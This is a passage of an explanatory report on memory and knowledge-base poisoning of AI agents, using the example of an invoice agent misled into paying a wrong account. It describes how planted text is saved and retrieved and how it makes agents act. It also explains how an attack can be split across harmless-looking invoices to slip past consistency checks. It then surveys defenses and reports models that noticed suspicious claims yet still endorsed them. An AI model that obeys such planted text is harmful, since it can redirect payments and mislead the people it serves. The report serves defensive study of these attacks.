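Insertion needs no separate factor, because if the software saved nothing during a run, that run's sessions are counted as sessions without retrieval. The table covers the single-domain trajectories run with GPT-5.6 Luna. Its last column shows the effect of text that the group tuned to each memory system.

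| Memory system | Insertion (%) | Retrieval (%) | Reach given retrieval (%) | Task-level reach (%) | Run-level reach (%) | Task-level reach, tuned text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 | 89.84 | 23.39 | 21.02 | 45.70 | 44.01 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 | 33.43 | 23.21 | 7.76 | 24.73 | 9.31 |
| Letta | 98.92 | 64.88 | 23.59 | 15.30 | 16.67 | 46.26 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 | 56.70 | 13.93 | 7.90 | 14.52 | 21.02 |
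| Memora | 97.85 | 86.18 | 23.65 | 20.38 | 38.71 | 29.76 |

Graphiti and A-MEM both saved the planted text almost every time, but Graphiti retrieved it 33.43 percent of the time and A-MEM 89.84 percent. Once it had retrieved the text, the agent acted on it about equally often, 23.21 percent of the time with Graphiti and 23.39 percent with A-MEM. Multiplying the two rates gives 7.76 percent for Graphiti and about 21 percent for A-MEM, and nearly all of that difference comes from retrieval.

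### Why some systems return the planted text more often

A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes. A search returns five notes, including linked ones, and the notes can contain much of the original wording. Memora extracts facts from a session but links each one to the full session. A search that finds a harmless fact can therefore bring back the whole session, including the planted text. These two systems had the highest retrieval rates.

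Graphiti also keeps the full session, but its searches return only short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run the group inspected, the store contained the planted text word for word, but the text was not among the facts returned to the agent. An auditor reading that store would have found an attack that had not reached the agent.

Mem0 keeps only extracted facts, and in about four out of ten runs nothing recognizable from the planted text survived. Letta has a small core memory that the agent always sees and larger stores that it searches. Letta's run-level reach was only 16.7 percent, but its task-level reach was almost as high. When the attack worked, it seems to have affected most later tasks, probably because the planted text had entered the core memory.

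These comparisons are between complete configurations, so some of the differences may come from settings such as the number of results per search. A-MEM returned 5 notes per search, and Mem0 returned up to 20 facts.

### Copies of the original entry

If the agent follows a planted instruction it retrieved, the software saves a record of that session, and the record may repeat the instruction. In the A-MEM sessions where the agent retrieved planted content, it retrieved only original entries in 60.3 percent, only later records in 8.0 percent, and both in 31.7 percent. In about 40 percent of these sessions, deleting the original entries shortly beforehand would not have stopped the agent from retrieving planted content.

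The invoice agent could store such a copy as a truthful record of an earlier payment to the wrong account, which might make the account look established. Yang and colleagues think several entries with the same instruction may reinforce one another in this way. Their software removes retrieved memories from a session's record before saving it. Systems that save everything the model saw might produce more copies.

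### The effect of tuning

Yang and colleagues tuned the planted text on separate practice tasks, and task-level reach rose for all five systems. The increase ranged from less than 2 percentage points for Graphiti to 31 points for Letta. Letta's retrieval rate rose only from 65 to 72 percent, but its reach given retrieval rose from 24 to 64 percent. Letta had looked safer than A-MEM and Memora with the untuned text, but it had the highest task-level reach of the five with the tuned text.

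Tuning also led to more copies. The share of retrievals that included a later entry rose from 40 to 63 percent for A-MEM and from 23 to 54 percent for Letta.

The group reused the tuned text with three other models, and Graphiti had the lowest task-level reach with each one. However, the choice of model could matter as much as the choice of memory system. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti returned planted content in 38 percent of later sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 0.3 percent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned planted content in every later session, and the agent acted on it in 15 percent.

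### When the memory is already full

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which is unrealistic for an agent that has worked at a firm for a year. The mixed-domain trajectories allow a fair comparison because the group ran the same tasks with and without the roughly 50 earlier conversations. Each system had 124 runs per condition, one for each pairing of 31 trajectories with four attacker goals.

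| Memory system | Retrieval, empty memory (%) | Retrieval, full memory (%) | Task-level reach, empty (%) | Task-level reach, full (%) | Run-level reach, empty (%) | Run-level reach, full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99 | 37.98 | 8.24 | 4.66 | 46.77 | 31.45 |
| Graphiti | 13.17 | 5.32 | 2.73 | 1.54 | 25.00 | 12.90 |
| Letta | 55.66 | 7.94 | 14.29 | 0.00 | 37.90 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 38.02 | 19.38 | 6.43 | 2.58 | 32.26 | 21.77 |
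| Memora | 74.42 | 44.18 | 8.44 | 5.32 | 60.48 | 45.16 |

The systems saved the planted text about as often as before, but later searches found it less often. The attack on Letta stopped working completely. With Memora, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45 percent of runs, although it did so in only about one in 19 later tasks.

When memory was empty at the time of the attack, planted entries lasted best in Letta. Their task-level reach stayed at around 15 percent even more than 30 sessions later, while in the other four systems it declined as sessions passed. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affect what Letta promotes to its core memory. In a separate test that fits this explanation, they planted the tuned text halfway through a single-domain trajectory instead of at the start. Letta's task-level reach fell from 46 to 7 percent, while Mem0's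 rose slightly, from 21 to 25 percent. An agent with a memory like Letta's may therefore be most vulnerable when it is new.

The earlier conversations were general chat, for example about documentaries to watch. Sunil and colleagues' experiment suggests that genuine records on the same subject as the planted text would compete with it more strongly.

MemoryDojo plants only one text per run, while a dishonest supplier can send another invoice every month. Its tasks are also synthetic, and a real working week would probably include more related work. The experiments didn't test any defenses, such as A-MemGuard, which looks for memories that conflict with the others. The rates are useful for comparing memory systems, but they don't estimate how often a protected agent at a real firm would pay the wrong account.

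### False facts and harmless-looking fragments

Agents act on some kinds of false entry much more readily than others. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, ran 486 cases with five models in simulated shopping, travel and finance. The agents saved the planted content in 77.4 percent of attempts. Later sessions loaded 86.3 percent of the saved entries, and the agents acted on 64.6 percent of those they had loaded. From start to finish, the attacks succeeded 41.9 percent of the time. (The product of the three averages is slightly higher, at 43.1 percent, because the rates vary between models and domains.)

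False facts succeeded in 73.6 percent of attempts, changes to the agent's actions in 35.5 percent and false preferences in 6.8 percent. Xie and colleagues use "preference" for attempts to bias a choice between options, where the agent often kept to its existing criteria. The 6.8 percent figure therefore doesn't cover the stored "preference" that leaks every invoice, because an instruction to forward invoices changes an action. A wrong account number is a false fact. In the finance cases, changed actions succeeded 38.4 percent of the time and false facts 58.5 percent.

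Whether an entry reached later sessions also depended on where the software stored it. Entries in automatically loaded memory always did, but only about half of those that the agent had to search for did. In most of the failures, the agent never searched. This fits the difference between Hermes and OpenClaw, and it makes automatically loaded memory the obvious place to check first.

A false entry may also look harmless when the software saves it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that shares its name with Wang and colleagues' attack, tested 1,227 cases on ten models. Without defenses, the agents gave the attacker's intended response in 62.6 percent of cases. The rate was 45.4 percent for a single openly harmful entry, 51.7 percent for an attack split across several entries, and 76.7 percent for an entry that matters only in a particular situation, such as the end-of-month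 report.

A consistency check before saving lowered these rates to 4.8, 22.5 and 27.8 percent. It worked best on the single harmful entry, where the harm is visible at the time of saving. An attacker targeting the invoice agent could use one invoice to mention that Norling has accounts at two banks, a second to say that payments to the second bank arrive sooner, and a third to give the number of the account there. Each statement could be true of an honest supplier, so a check that reads them one at a time is unlikely to reject any of them. To catch the attack, somebody would have to read the three statements together or ask Norling whether it has a second account.

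## Integrity, provenance and truth

The firm can phone Norling to check whether the stored statement that Norling has a second bank account is true. Most technical checks on stored content establish something other than truth, such as that a page hasn't changed since Tuesday. People say "verified" in both cases. The word covers at least five different questions, and an entry can pass the checks for four of them and still cause a payment to go to the wrong account.

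### Five questions

An entry has integrity if no one has changed it without authorization. Software can detect any change by comparing the entry with an earlier copy, but it can't distinguish a permitted correction from tampering unless the firm also records which changes it approved.

Authorship, or who wrote an entry, is one part of provenance, the record of where the entry came from and what people or programs have done to it since. A login record or digital signature links the text to an account or secret key, but not to the person who was using it.

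An author also needs authority, meaning the right to say or order this particular thing. Norling may state its own postal address and ask for payment, but it may not tell the agent to skip the approval step. The text itself can't establish this authority, so the firm has to write down who may decide what. Software can then check the author against that rule.

To find out whether an entry is true, somebody has to compare it with what it describes, or with a source that the entry's author doesn't control, such as the bank.

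Finally, an entry is current if nothing later has replaced or withdrawn it. Norling's account number may have been right in 2024 but be wrong today. The firm has to check repeatedly for later events, such as a correction notice or a letter from the supplier.

The answers come apart in ordinary cases.

| Entry | Unchanged? | Author known? | Author entitled? | True? | Current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
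| Supplier page signed by the finance department, with a wrong account number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Genuine encyclopedia page during an act of vandalism | Yes, it matches the live site | Only as an account or network address | To edit, but not to vandalize | No | Yes, until an editor reverts it |
| Retracted medical paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| Anonymous post that is right | Unknown | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
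| True document with one planted instruction | Yes | Yes | To state facts, but not to give orders | The facts are | Yes |
| Agent's own summary of an untrusted page | Yes | The agent, drawing on a stranger | No more than the stranger was | Unknown | Unknown |

The supplier page can be wrong without an attacker. If a clerk in the finance department swaps two digits and signs the page, it still passes every technical check.

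For the opposite case, suppose an anonymous forum post correctly warns that a gang is forging Norling's invoices. An agent that discards everything without a known author would miss the warning. The post is a good reason to phone Norling, but not to change a payment.

Some genuine documents contain planted instructions. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported on published papers containing prompts for AI reviewers. The findings of such a paper may be sound, but its author has no right to instruct the reviewer. Authority can therefore vary between sentences in the same file, and a signature can't show this because it covers the whole file.

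### A check that passes on a poisoned page

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text. A toy version for an eight-digit account number multiplies each digit by its position, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Norling's real number, 4417 2093, gives a sum of 140 and a fingerprint of 43.

On Monday the contractor replaces it with his own number, 5082 6614, whose sum is 142 and fingerprint is 45. On Tuesday the firm introduces integrity checks, and the software records a fingerprint for every page, including 45 for Norling's. Each night it recalculates the fingerprint, gets 45 and reports that the page is intact. On Friday the accountant notices the mistake and restores the real number. This correction changes the fingerprint to 43 and triggers the software's first alarm.

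If x_0 is the text at the first hashing and x_t the text at time t, the check is

H(x_t) = H(x_0)

Passing it shows that the two texts are the same. It is no evidence about what happened before the first hashing. (The toy hash is also easy to fool, because many account numbers share a fingerprint. Cryptographers designed real ones such as SHA-256 so that nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint in practice.)

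Someone who can edit a page may also be able to edit its stored fingerprint. A signed manifest guards against this by listing the fingerprints of all the pages. A trusted person or program signs the list with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then detect a change to the list or a missing page. In the example, the finance department would have signed the 45.

Version history would help more here, because it goes back before Tuesday and would show the change. An access log would show which account made the change, but not whether it was the contractor or somebody using his password. Both work only if the contractor can't edit them, and neither can show which number belongs to Norling.

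A public timestamp on a file's hash proves that the file existed by that time. Gracia (2026) used this in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* to show that he had written his research plans before seeing results. For three steps of the study, however, the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so, as he acknowledges, only his own logs support the claim that the plan came first.

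### Editing an encyclopedia before the snapshot

The contractor's page became corrupted just before someone made the reference copy. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could deliberately corrupt a Wikipedia article just before it was copied. Developers usually download snapshots of Wikipedia rather than copy the live site. At the time, Wikipedia's software made these snapshots twice a month, going through the articles in a fixed order and publishing its progress. From past snapshots, the researchers could predict when the software would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes.

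An attacker could therefore vandalize an article shortly before the snapshot captures it. Even if editors soon repaired the live page, the snapshot would keep the false version. About 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour. Taking into account these delays and the errors in their predictions of snapshot times, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot's copies of 6.5 percent of English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. They made no edits, and they note that blocks and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates. Those limits would matter little to someone who wants to change only one article.

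They were concerned with training models, but a knowledge base built from a snapshot would contain the same false pages. Publishing a hash of the snapshot wouldn't help, since it would match the vandalized text. They proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back and applying the repairs that trusted editors made in the meantime. On the English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reversions that arrive in time from 50 to 90 percent.

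Hashes work against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes what a web address serves after a curator has added it to a dataset. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses belong to expired domains that anyone can buy. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either of two large collections. If the curator hashed the images before the domain changed hands, a downloader can detect the substitution. However, images with harmless changes also fail the check. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

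Six of the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues studied began publishing hashes, and the team added a hash check to the most popular download tool. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem. In May 2025, two years after the Carlini paper, US security agencies, including the cybersecurity agency CISA, and foreign partners published *AI Data Security*. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance warns of both attacks and recommends hashes, provenance tracking and credentials from data providers.

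### Content credentials

Hashes and signatures can also be stored with a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for this called Content Credentials. When a camera or editing program makes or changes a file, it can attach a signed record of what it did and a hash of the content. A reader's software then checks whether the file or the record has been altered since, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

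If Norling's invoicing software did this, the firm could detect an invoice that somebody had intercepted and altered. It would learn less about an invoice sent by a stranger. C2PA says that provenance alone can't show whether content is true. The core standard also leaves out the identity of people and organizations, which a firm most wants to know before paying an invoice, though extensions can add it.

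Missing credentials prove little, because using them is voluntary and anyone can strip them from a file. Watermarks or a fingerprint lookup can sometimes recover a removed record. The record may also have gaps, for example when somebody crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard. When another program next signs the picture, its signature implicitly covers the crop as well.

### Authentic papers that no longer count

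Old copies of a retracted paper have the same text and author names as the original, so they will pass checks of integrity and authorship. A retraction also doesn't always mean that the findings were false, since a plagiarized result may well be true. Among about 12,700 likely matches between a database of retractions and a scientific training collection, Gracia found that 27 percent of the notices cited errors or unreliable results and 11 percent cited plagiarism.

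AI tools handle retractions badly. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for a topic overview, a list of relevant articles and a summary, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, giving five correct answers for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools marketed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't give five correct answers for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on rarely updated databases.

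Those tools have since changed, but reading more carefully doesn't much help a model that has no access to later information. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted well before the models' training data ended. The models answered that 82 to 88 percent had not been retracted. They often explained that the text contained no sign of a retraction, which is usually true of an old copy. Checking the paper's status online would answer the question.

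*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for tools that cite research. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines it as

R_a = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

The denominator is at least 1, to avoid dividing by zero. The score is easy to compute but treats all citations alike. An answer that cites 20 papers and relies mainly on one retracted trial would score 0.95.

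Storing the status next to the text seems to help a great deal. Gracia showed five models 59 passages of EU law, each as first published and as officially corrected, and asked which version applied. With no labels, the models chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, which is about chance. When both versions were dated and the corrected one was marked as a correction, the four larger models chose it 99 to 100 percent of the time. The labels made the answer nearly obvious, but a knowledge base can supply such labels too. If the firm keeps Norling's old account number, it should mark the number as replaced and give the date. *MoM* (2026) applies a similar idea to agent memory, recording the status of each fact along with its source.

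### How models weigh their sources

A capable model might be able to judge the credibility of sources by itself. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and things, attributed to invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

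Repetition overturned this ranking. When a table from one social media user appeared twice and the government's table appeared once, all 13 models favored the social media version. When a single copy was attributed to two users, the models still favored the government's table. They responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. An attacker might exploit this by putting the same wrong account number on two pages.

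Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training reduced the effect in one small model by up to 79.2 percent. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so current agents may do better. But the models could judge sources only by their names, and anyone who can edit a knowledge base can put "Civil Registry" at the top of a page.

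Models can also be swayed by the look of rigor. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), a model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and then made its own. The researchers measured the influence of one source as

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is that source's figure and c is the average of the others. A value of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 that it followed the source. In one trial the others put customer retention at about 82 percent, while an analyst claimed 49 percent with an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the margin was suspicious, then estimated 52 to 55 percent, which is an influence of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

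Across six models, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. Yet every model identified the impossible margin at least 95 percent of the time when shown the retention claim alone and asked for a statistical review. A checklist of the exact flaws reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.39, but it also reduced that of valid ones by 0.18. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism, which seems a little harsh for Opus because the useful effect was twice as large as the harmful one. On Qwen 32B, however, the checklist increased the influence of impossible statistics.

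These results favor asking a model to check one claim at a time, and having software supply the facts about who wrote it.

### Labels that survive a summary

Software can label a web page as untrusted when the agent reads it, but that label may not carry over when the agent summarizes the page and saves the summary under its own name. *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that provenance is usually the first thing lost when a system merges memories, because the system replaces many sourced entries with one summary that lists no sources.

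Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tried to prevent this. Each memory entry carries a signature, links to the "parent" entries that the agent was reading when it wrote the new one, and a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new entry. The new entry's level is

trust(c) = the largest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

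where τ is a threshold that the developer sets. If a note about Norling draws heavily on the finance department's page (level 0) and on an invoice from outside (level 3), it gets level 3. The software can then refuse to let the note justify a payment.

In one test, an agent summarized an outside vendor's document in its first session and retrieved only the summary in its second. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and the agent sent an email it shouldn't have. MemLineage kept the summary labeled as external and blocked the email. Signatures alone stopped only one of three kinds of memory attack, the one in which the planted entries lacked a registered signature. MemLineage stopped all three, but the attacks followed a fixed script, so the result shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would work in practice. In a trial with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex,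 the harmful action occurred in 5 of 20 runs without a defense and in none with MemLineage.

The weights are MemLineage's weak point. The simplest method gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, which labels too many harmless notes as untrusted. Another uses a second language model to estimate each entry's influence. Suppose its estimate is 0.9 for the first summary and falls by 30 percent with each further summary of a summary. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives the fourth round, at a weight of about 0.31, but disappears in the fifth, at about 0.22. MemLineage then treats the entry as trusted, because that is its default when no parent passes the threshold. An attacker who could get the second model to give low estimates would also remove the label. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this and suggest that cautious developers reverse the default, although this would cause more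 false alarms.

Recording an agent's sources as it works is more reliable than reconstructing them afterward. The system in *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares each sentence an agent has written with the texts it had read. It identified the right type of source (the user, the web or the model itself) for 66 to 79 percent of sentences, depending on which model had written them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that software record the source, time, author, supporting evidence and how the content was transformed whenever it saves a memory. But a log that nobody can alter makes it hard to honor a person's request to delete their data, as *Always-On Agents* points out.

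### What an audit can certify

An auditor of the invoice agent's knowledge base could truthfully sign a statement like this: "On December 4, every supplier page matched the manifest that the finance department signed on December 1. The department is allowed to set account numbers under its rules. On December 3, the suppliers on the attached list confirmed their account numbers by phone."

This covers integrity since December 1, authorship provided the department has kept its key secret, and authority under the firm's own rules. It covers truth only for the account numbers on the list on the day of the calls. The auditor can't vouch for the postal addresses on the same pages, or for anything that happened before the firm had a copy it could trust. He also can't promise that a page without false statements is free of instructions that would mislead an agent, because checking for those requires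 other tests. If Norling changes banks on December 5, the signature on its page will still be valid, so the firm will need a way to learn of the change before it pays the next invoice.

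## Auditing a knowledge base and the documents it returns

The auditor could confirm some account numbers because somebody had phoned the suppliers. Nobody can check every statement in a large knowledge base that way, so researchers have looked for ways to detect planted entries automatically, from their text or their effect on the agent's answers.

### Three times to check

A firm can check a document when somebody adds it, check the whole knowledge base from time to time, or check the documents that a search has just returned.

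A check on admission can keep a bad page from reaching the agent, and the firm can consider who submitted the page. But the firm doesn't yet know which requests will retrieve the page, and the check misses later edits unless the firm treats every edit as a new document. For example, the contractor changed Norling's account number on a page the firm had accepted long before.

A periodic check of the whole store covers such edits and can compare every page with every other. It also covers entries that no request has retrieved yet, such as those that come up only when a trigger appears. In a large store, however, it can raise too many false alarms. If an attacker has planted five texts among 2.7 million, and a filter catches all five but wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones, reviewers have about 27,000 texts to read. With 3,000 supplier pages, the same error rate would produce only about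 30 false alarms, so a small firm could use a check that would be impractical for Wikipedia.

A check run at query time examines the request, the retrieved documents and sometimes the answer. It can use slower methods because it covers only a handful of texts. But it misses any planted text that the search didn't return, and if the attacker wrote every retrieved document, it has no honest one to compare them with.

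### Five planted texts per question

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a handful of planted texts can decide a model's answer even when the store holds millions. The attacker picks a question and the false answer he wants. In the harder version of the attack, he can't read the store or query the search engine or the model. He uses his own language model to write short passages that support the false answer, then puts the question at the start of each one. The question gets the passage retrieved, and the rest of the passage misleads the model.

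Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question and tested 100 questions per store, ten at a time. Google's PaLM 2, now long out of date, gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the questions with a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, 99 percent with 5.2 million, and 91 percent with 8.8 million texts from the web. When they planted only the questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 2 to 6 percent of the time, so ordinary mistakes explain little of the result.

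The attack uses five texts per question, so an attacker would need about 1,000 to give false account numbers for 200 suppliers, and somebody might notice those. Five might be enough to misdirect only the payments meant for Norling. Employees won't all phrase the request the same way, but when the researchers reworded the questions, the three success rates fell only to 87, 93 and 79 percent.

The number of texts returned mattered more. The search returned five texts, as many as the attacker had planted, and in the smallest store 96 percent of the returned texts were planted. When the search returned more than five, the results included more clean texts and the attack worked less often. The attack also worked less often against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, succeeding in 52 to 72 percent of cases.

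The group tried two checks that a firm could run on its whole knowledge base. A filter for improbable text couldn't catch most of the planted texts without also flagging a large share of the clean ones, because a language model had written the planted texts in fluent prose. Removing exact duplicates left the attack's success rates unchanged.

### Faithful to the wrong page

Developers often grade a RAG system on faithfulness, which is how well the retrieved text supports the answer. This helps catch a model that makes things up, but it doesn't check whether the retrieved text is correct. If Norling's page gives the contractor's account number and the agent repeats it, the answer is perfectly faithful. An agent that knew the real number and gave that instead would score worse.

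Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy RAG* that two well-known evaluation tools, RAGAS and ARES, score answers against the retrieved text without checking whether anyone has tampered with it. Measures of search quality also miss tampering, because they reward relevance and attackers deliberately make their text relevant. A firm that monitored only these scores could see excellent results throughout an attack.

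### Answering from each document alone

One way to limit a planted text's influence is to stop it from affecting how the model reads the other documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with RobustRAG, a method that isolates the documents and then aggregates the answers.

Suppose five documents give Norling's account number: the supplier page, the contract and three old payment confirmations. RobustRAG gives the model the question five times, each time with only one of the documents, and the model may answer "I don't know" if that document doesn't help. RobustRAG then returns the most common answer.

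If the attacker has poisoned one of the five documents, the real number wins by four votes to one, however persuasive his page is. The page could claim that the other four documents are out of date, which might persuade a model that read all five together. But when the model reads each document alone, the page produces only one wrong answer. If he has poisoned three, his number wins by three votes to two, and the employee sees no sign of the attack in the result.

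Counting votes works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers can express the same thing in different words. For these, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords that reach a threshold and has the model answer again from those alone, without the documents. For short answers, the threshold was

μ = min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With ten such answers, a keyword has to appear in two, so one planted document can't get a new word through by itself. With five or fewer, the threshold is at most one and every keyword gets through. The protection is therefore thin when few documents address the question.

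A second version, better suited to long texts, adds up the model's next-token probabilities across the separate documents. No probability can exceed 1, which caps the influence of each document at every step.

### What the certificate guarantees

Isolation makes it possible to prove that some answers will survive an attack. Suppose the attacker may plant k′ of the k retrieved documents. His documents push out the k′ lowest-ranked clean ones, so k − k′ clean documents remain. Let v_1 be the number of their votes for the leading answer and v_2 the number for the runner-up. The leading answer is certain to win if

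v_1 − v_2 > k′

In the Norling example, the guarantee holds with one planted document, which leaves four clean votes to none, because 4 is greater than 1. It also holds with two planted documents, which leave three clean votes to none. It fails with three, which leave two clean votes to none, because 2 is not greater than 3. It also fails with a single planted document if only the supplier page gives the number, because the vote could then be tied at one each. Many facts in a company's knowledge base appear on only one page.

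Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test questions that RobustRAG will answer correctly whatever an attacker writes, even one who knows the defense in full. When the attacker planted one of ten documents, certified accuracy was 69 to 71 percent for multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent for short answers. It fell to zero when the attacker planted five. The tests used two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and 100 questions from each dataset.

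Real attacks did less harm than the worst case. When one document in ten was planted, undefended models gave the attacker's short answer 37 to 97 percent of the time, and models using RobustRAG gave it 3 to 15 percent of the time. Against an undefended Mistral model, one PoisonedRAG text in ten succeeded on 80 percent of recent-news questions. This casts doubt on the claim in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer.

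The certificate applies to a set of test questions. Computing it requires the correct answer and documents known to be clean, so nobody can compute it for a payment the agent is about to make. It also assumes that the search returns more useful clean documents than planted ones. The RobustRAG group considers this reasonable for web search, where an attacker would struggle to capture most of the top results. It is less reasonable for a company wiki, where a contractor can write ten pages almost as easily as one. In most of *AgentPoison*'s test cases, every retrieved entry was planted, so a vote would have had no clean answers to count.

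Isolation also causes problems when an agent needs more than one document to make a decision. For example, whether to pay a 9,000-euro invoice depends on both the supplier page and the payment rules. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single document can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into parts.

### Filters that look for signs of tampering

Other defenses try to recognize planted texts and discard them before the model answers. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters. A clustering filter re-embeds the retrieved texts with a different model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest. An overlap filter discards any text whose opening words nearly repeat the question. A consistency filter has a language model answer the question from memory and drops texts that strongly contradict its answer, unless they contain evidence of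 a genuine update. By default, the consistency filter runs only when the other two disagree.

The tests of TRIS used GPT-3.5-turbo, another very old model, and 100 questions from each of three sets. Each question had five PoisonedRAG texts, and the search returned 50 documents.

| Question set | Attack success, no defense (%) | Attack success, TRIS (%) | Correct answers, no attack (%) | Correct answers under attack, no defense (%) | Correct answers under attack, TRIS (%) |
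|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67 | 3 | 76 | 33 | 74 |
| HotpotQA | 87 | 14 | 74 | 13 | 58 |
| MS MARCO | 64 | 4 | 82 | 32 | 76 |

The filters succeed mostly because PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the question. On Natural Questions, the overlap filter alone cut attack success from 67 to 4 percent. When the researchers reworded those openings, the search still returned nearly all the planted texts, and the overlap filter caught almost none. Attack success was then 32 percent without the consistency filter and 15 percent with it.

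TRIS also needs plenty of clean documents. When the search returned only five documents, attacks succeeded 85 to 93 percent of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of clustering so few texts. A simpler problem is that five planted texts can fill all five places, in which case the largest cluster contains only the attacker's texts.

In the researchers' smaller test with 30 questions per set, a well-tuned version of RobustRAG, a competing method, held attack success to 6.7 percent on Natural Questions and 3.3 percent on HotpotQA. However, RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 language model calls per question, while TRIS needs only one in its default form.

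Giri and colleagues take a different approach, giving each answer a score and leaving the decision to whoever reads it. Their evaluation agent calculates a trust index

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how strongly the documents support the answer, C how well they agree with each other, and P the estimated probability of tampering. P draws on signs such as phrases that try to override instructions, odd formatting and contradictions within a document. The agent flags anything with T below 0.5. A high P alone can't lower T by more than 0.25, so when P exceeds 0.7 the agent also multiplies T by

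1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.7)/0.3

For example, a T of 0.59 with P at 0.9 drops to 0.43, and the agent flags it.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, the evaluation agent judged 91 of 100 samples correctly. Only 15 samples were poisoned, so a system that trusted everything would have scored 85. The agent raised no false alarms but caught only 6 of the 15 poisoned samples. In separate runs for each kind of tampering, it caught all 15 planted instructions, 8 of 15 added contradictions, 3 of 15 subtle qualifications and none of the 15 swapped names or numbers.

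A wrong account number is an example of a swapped number. The page supports the agent's answer, so F, which measures faithfulness, is high, and C is probably high too if no other page gives a number. P averaged about 0.32 for such swaps. If F and C were both 0.9, T would be about 0.85, and the payment would go through. When Giri and colleagues used F alone, it caught no poisoned samples.

On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, accuracy was 73 percent, 12 points lower than if every sample had been trusted, because clean and poisoned samples got similar scores. The best threshold also varied with the answering model. One model's cautious phrasing lowered the measured support for its answers and caused more than 20 false alarms among 85 clean samples. A firm would therefore have to calibrate the index on its own documents and model. Even then, the index would only detect tampering, and these tests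 didn't measure how often the answering model based its answers on the planted text.

### When the planted documents agree

A model may notice a problem with a document and still rely on it. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to look for contradictions among the retrieved documents and ignore suspicious claims. Attack success fell only from 34 to 24 percent, and they report that the model noted the contradictions while reasoning but then endorsed false claims. Pradhan and Goley's models behaved similarly with impossible statistics.

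Cordon-MAS therefore keeps the retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. An extractor reads the documents and turns them into short factual claims, each labeled with its source. An auditor compares the claims, a gate decides whether the accepted ones are enough to answer the question, and a synthesizer writes the answer from those alone. This should work well against planted instructions, since a command isn't a factual claim. False facts have to get past the auditor, which scores each claim by

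R = I × (1 − S)

Here I is the claim's influence on the answer, and S is the share of other documents' claims on the same subject that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim if R exceeds 0.65.

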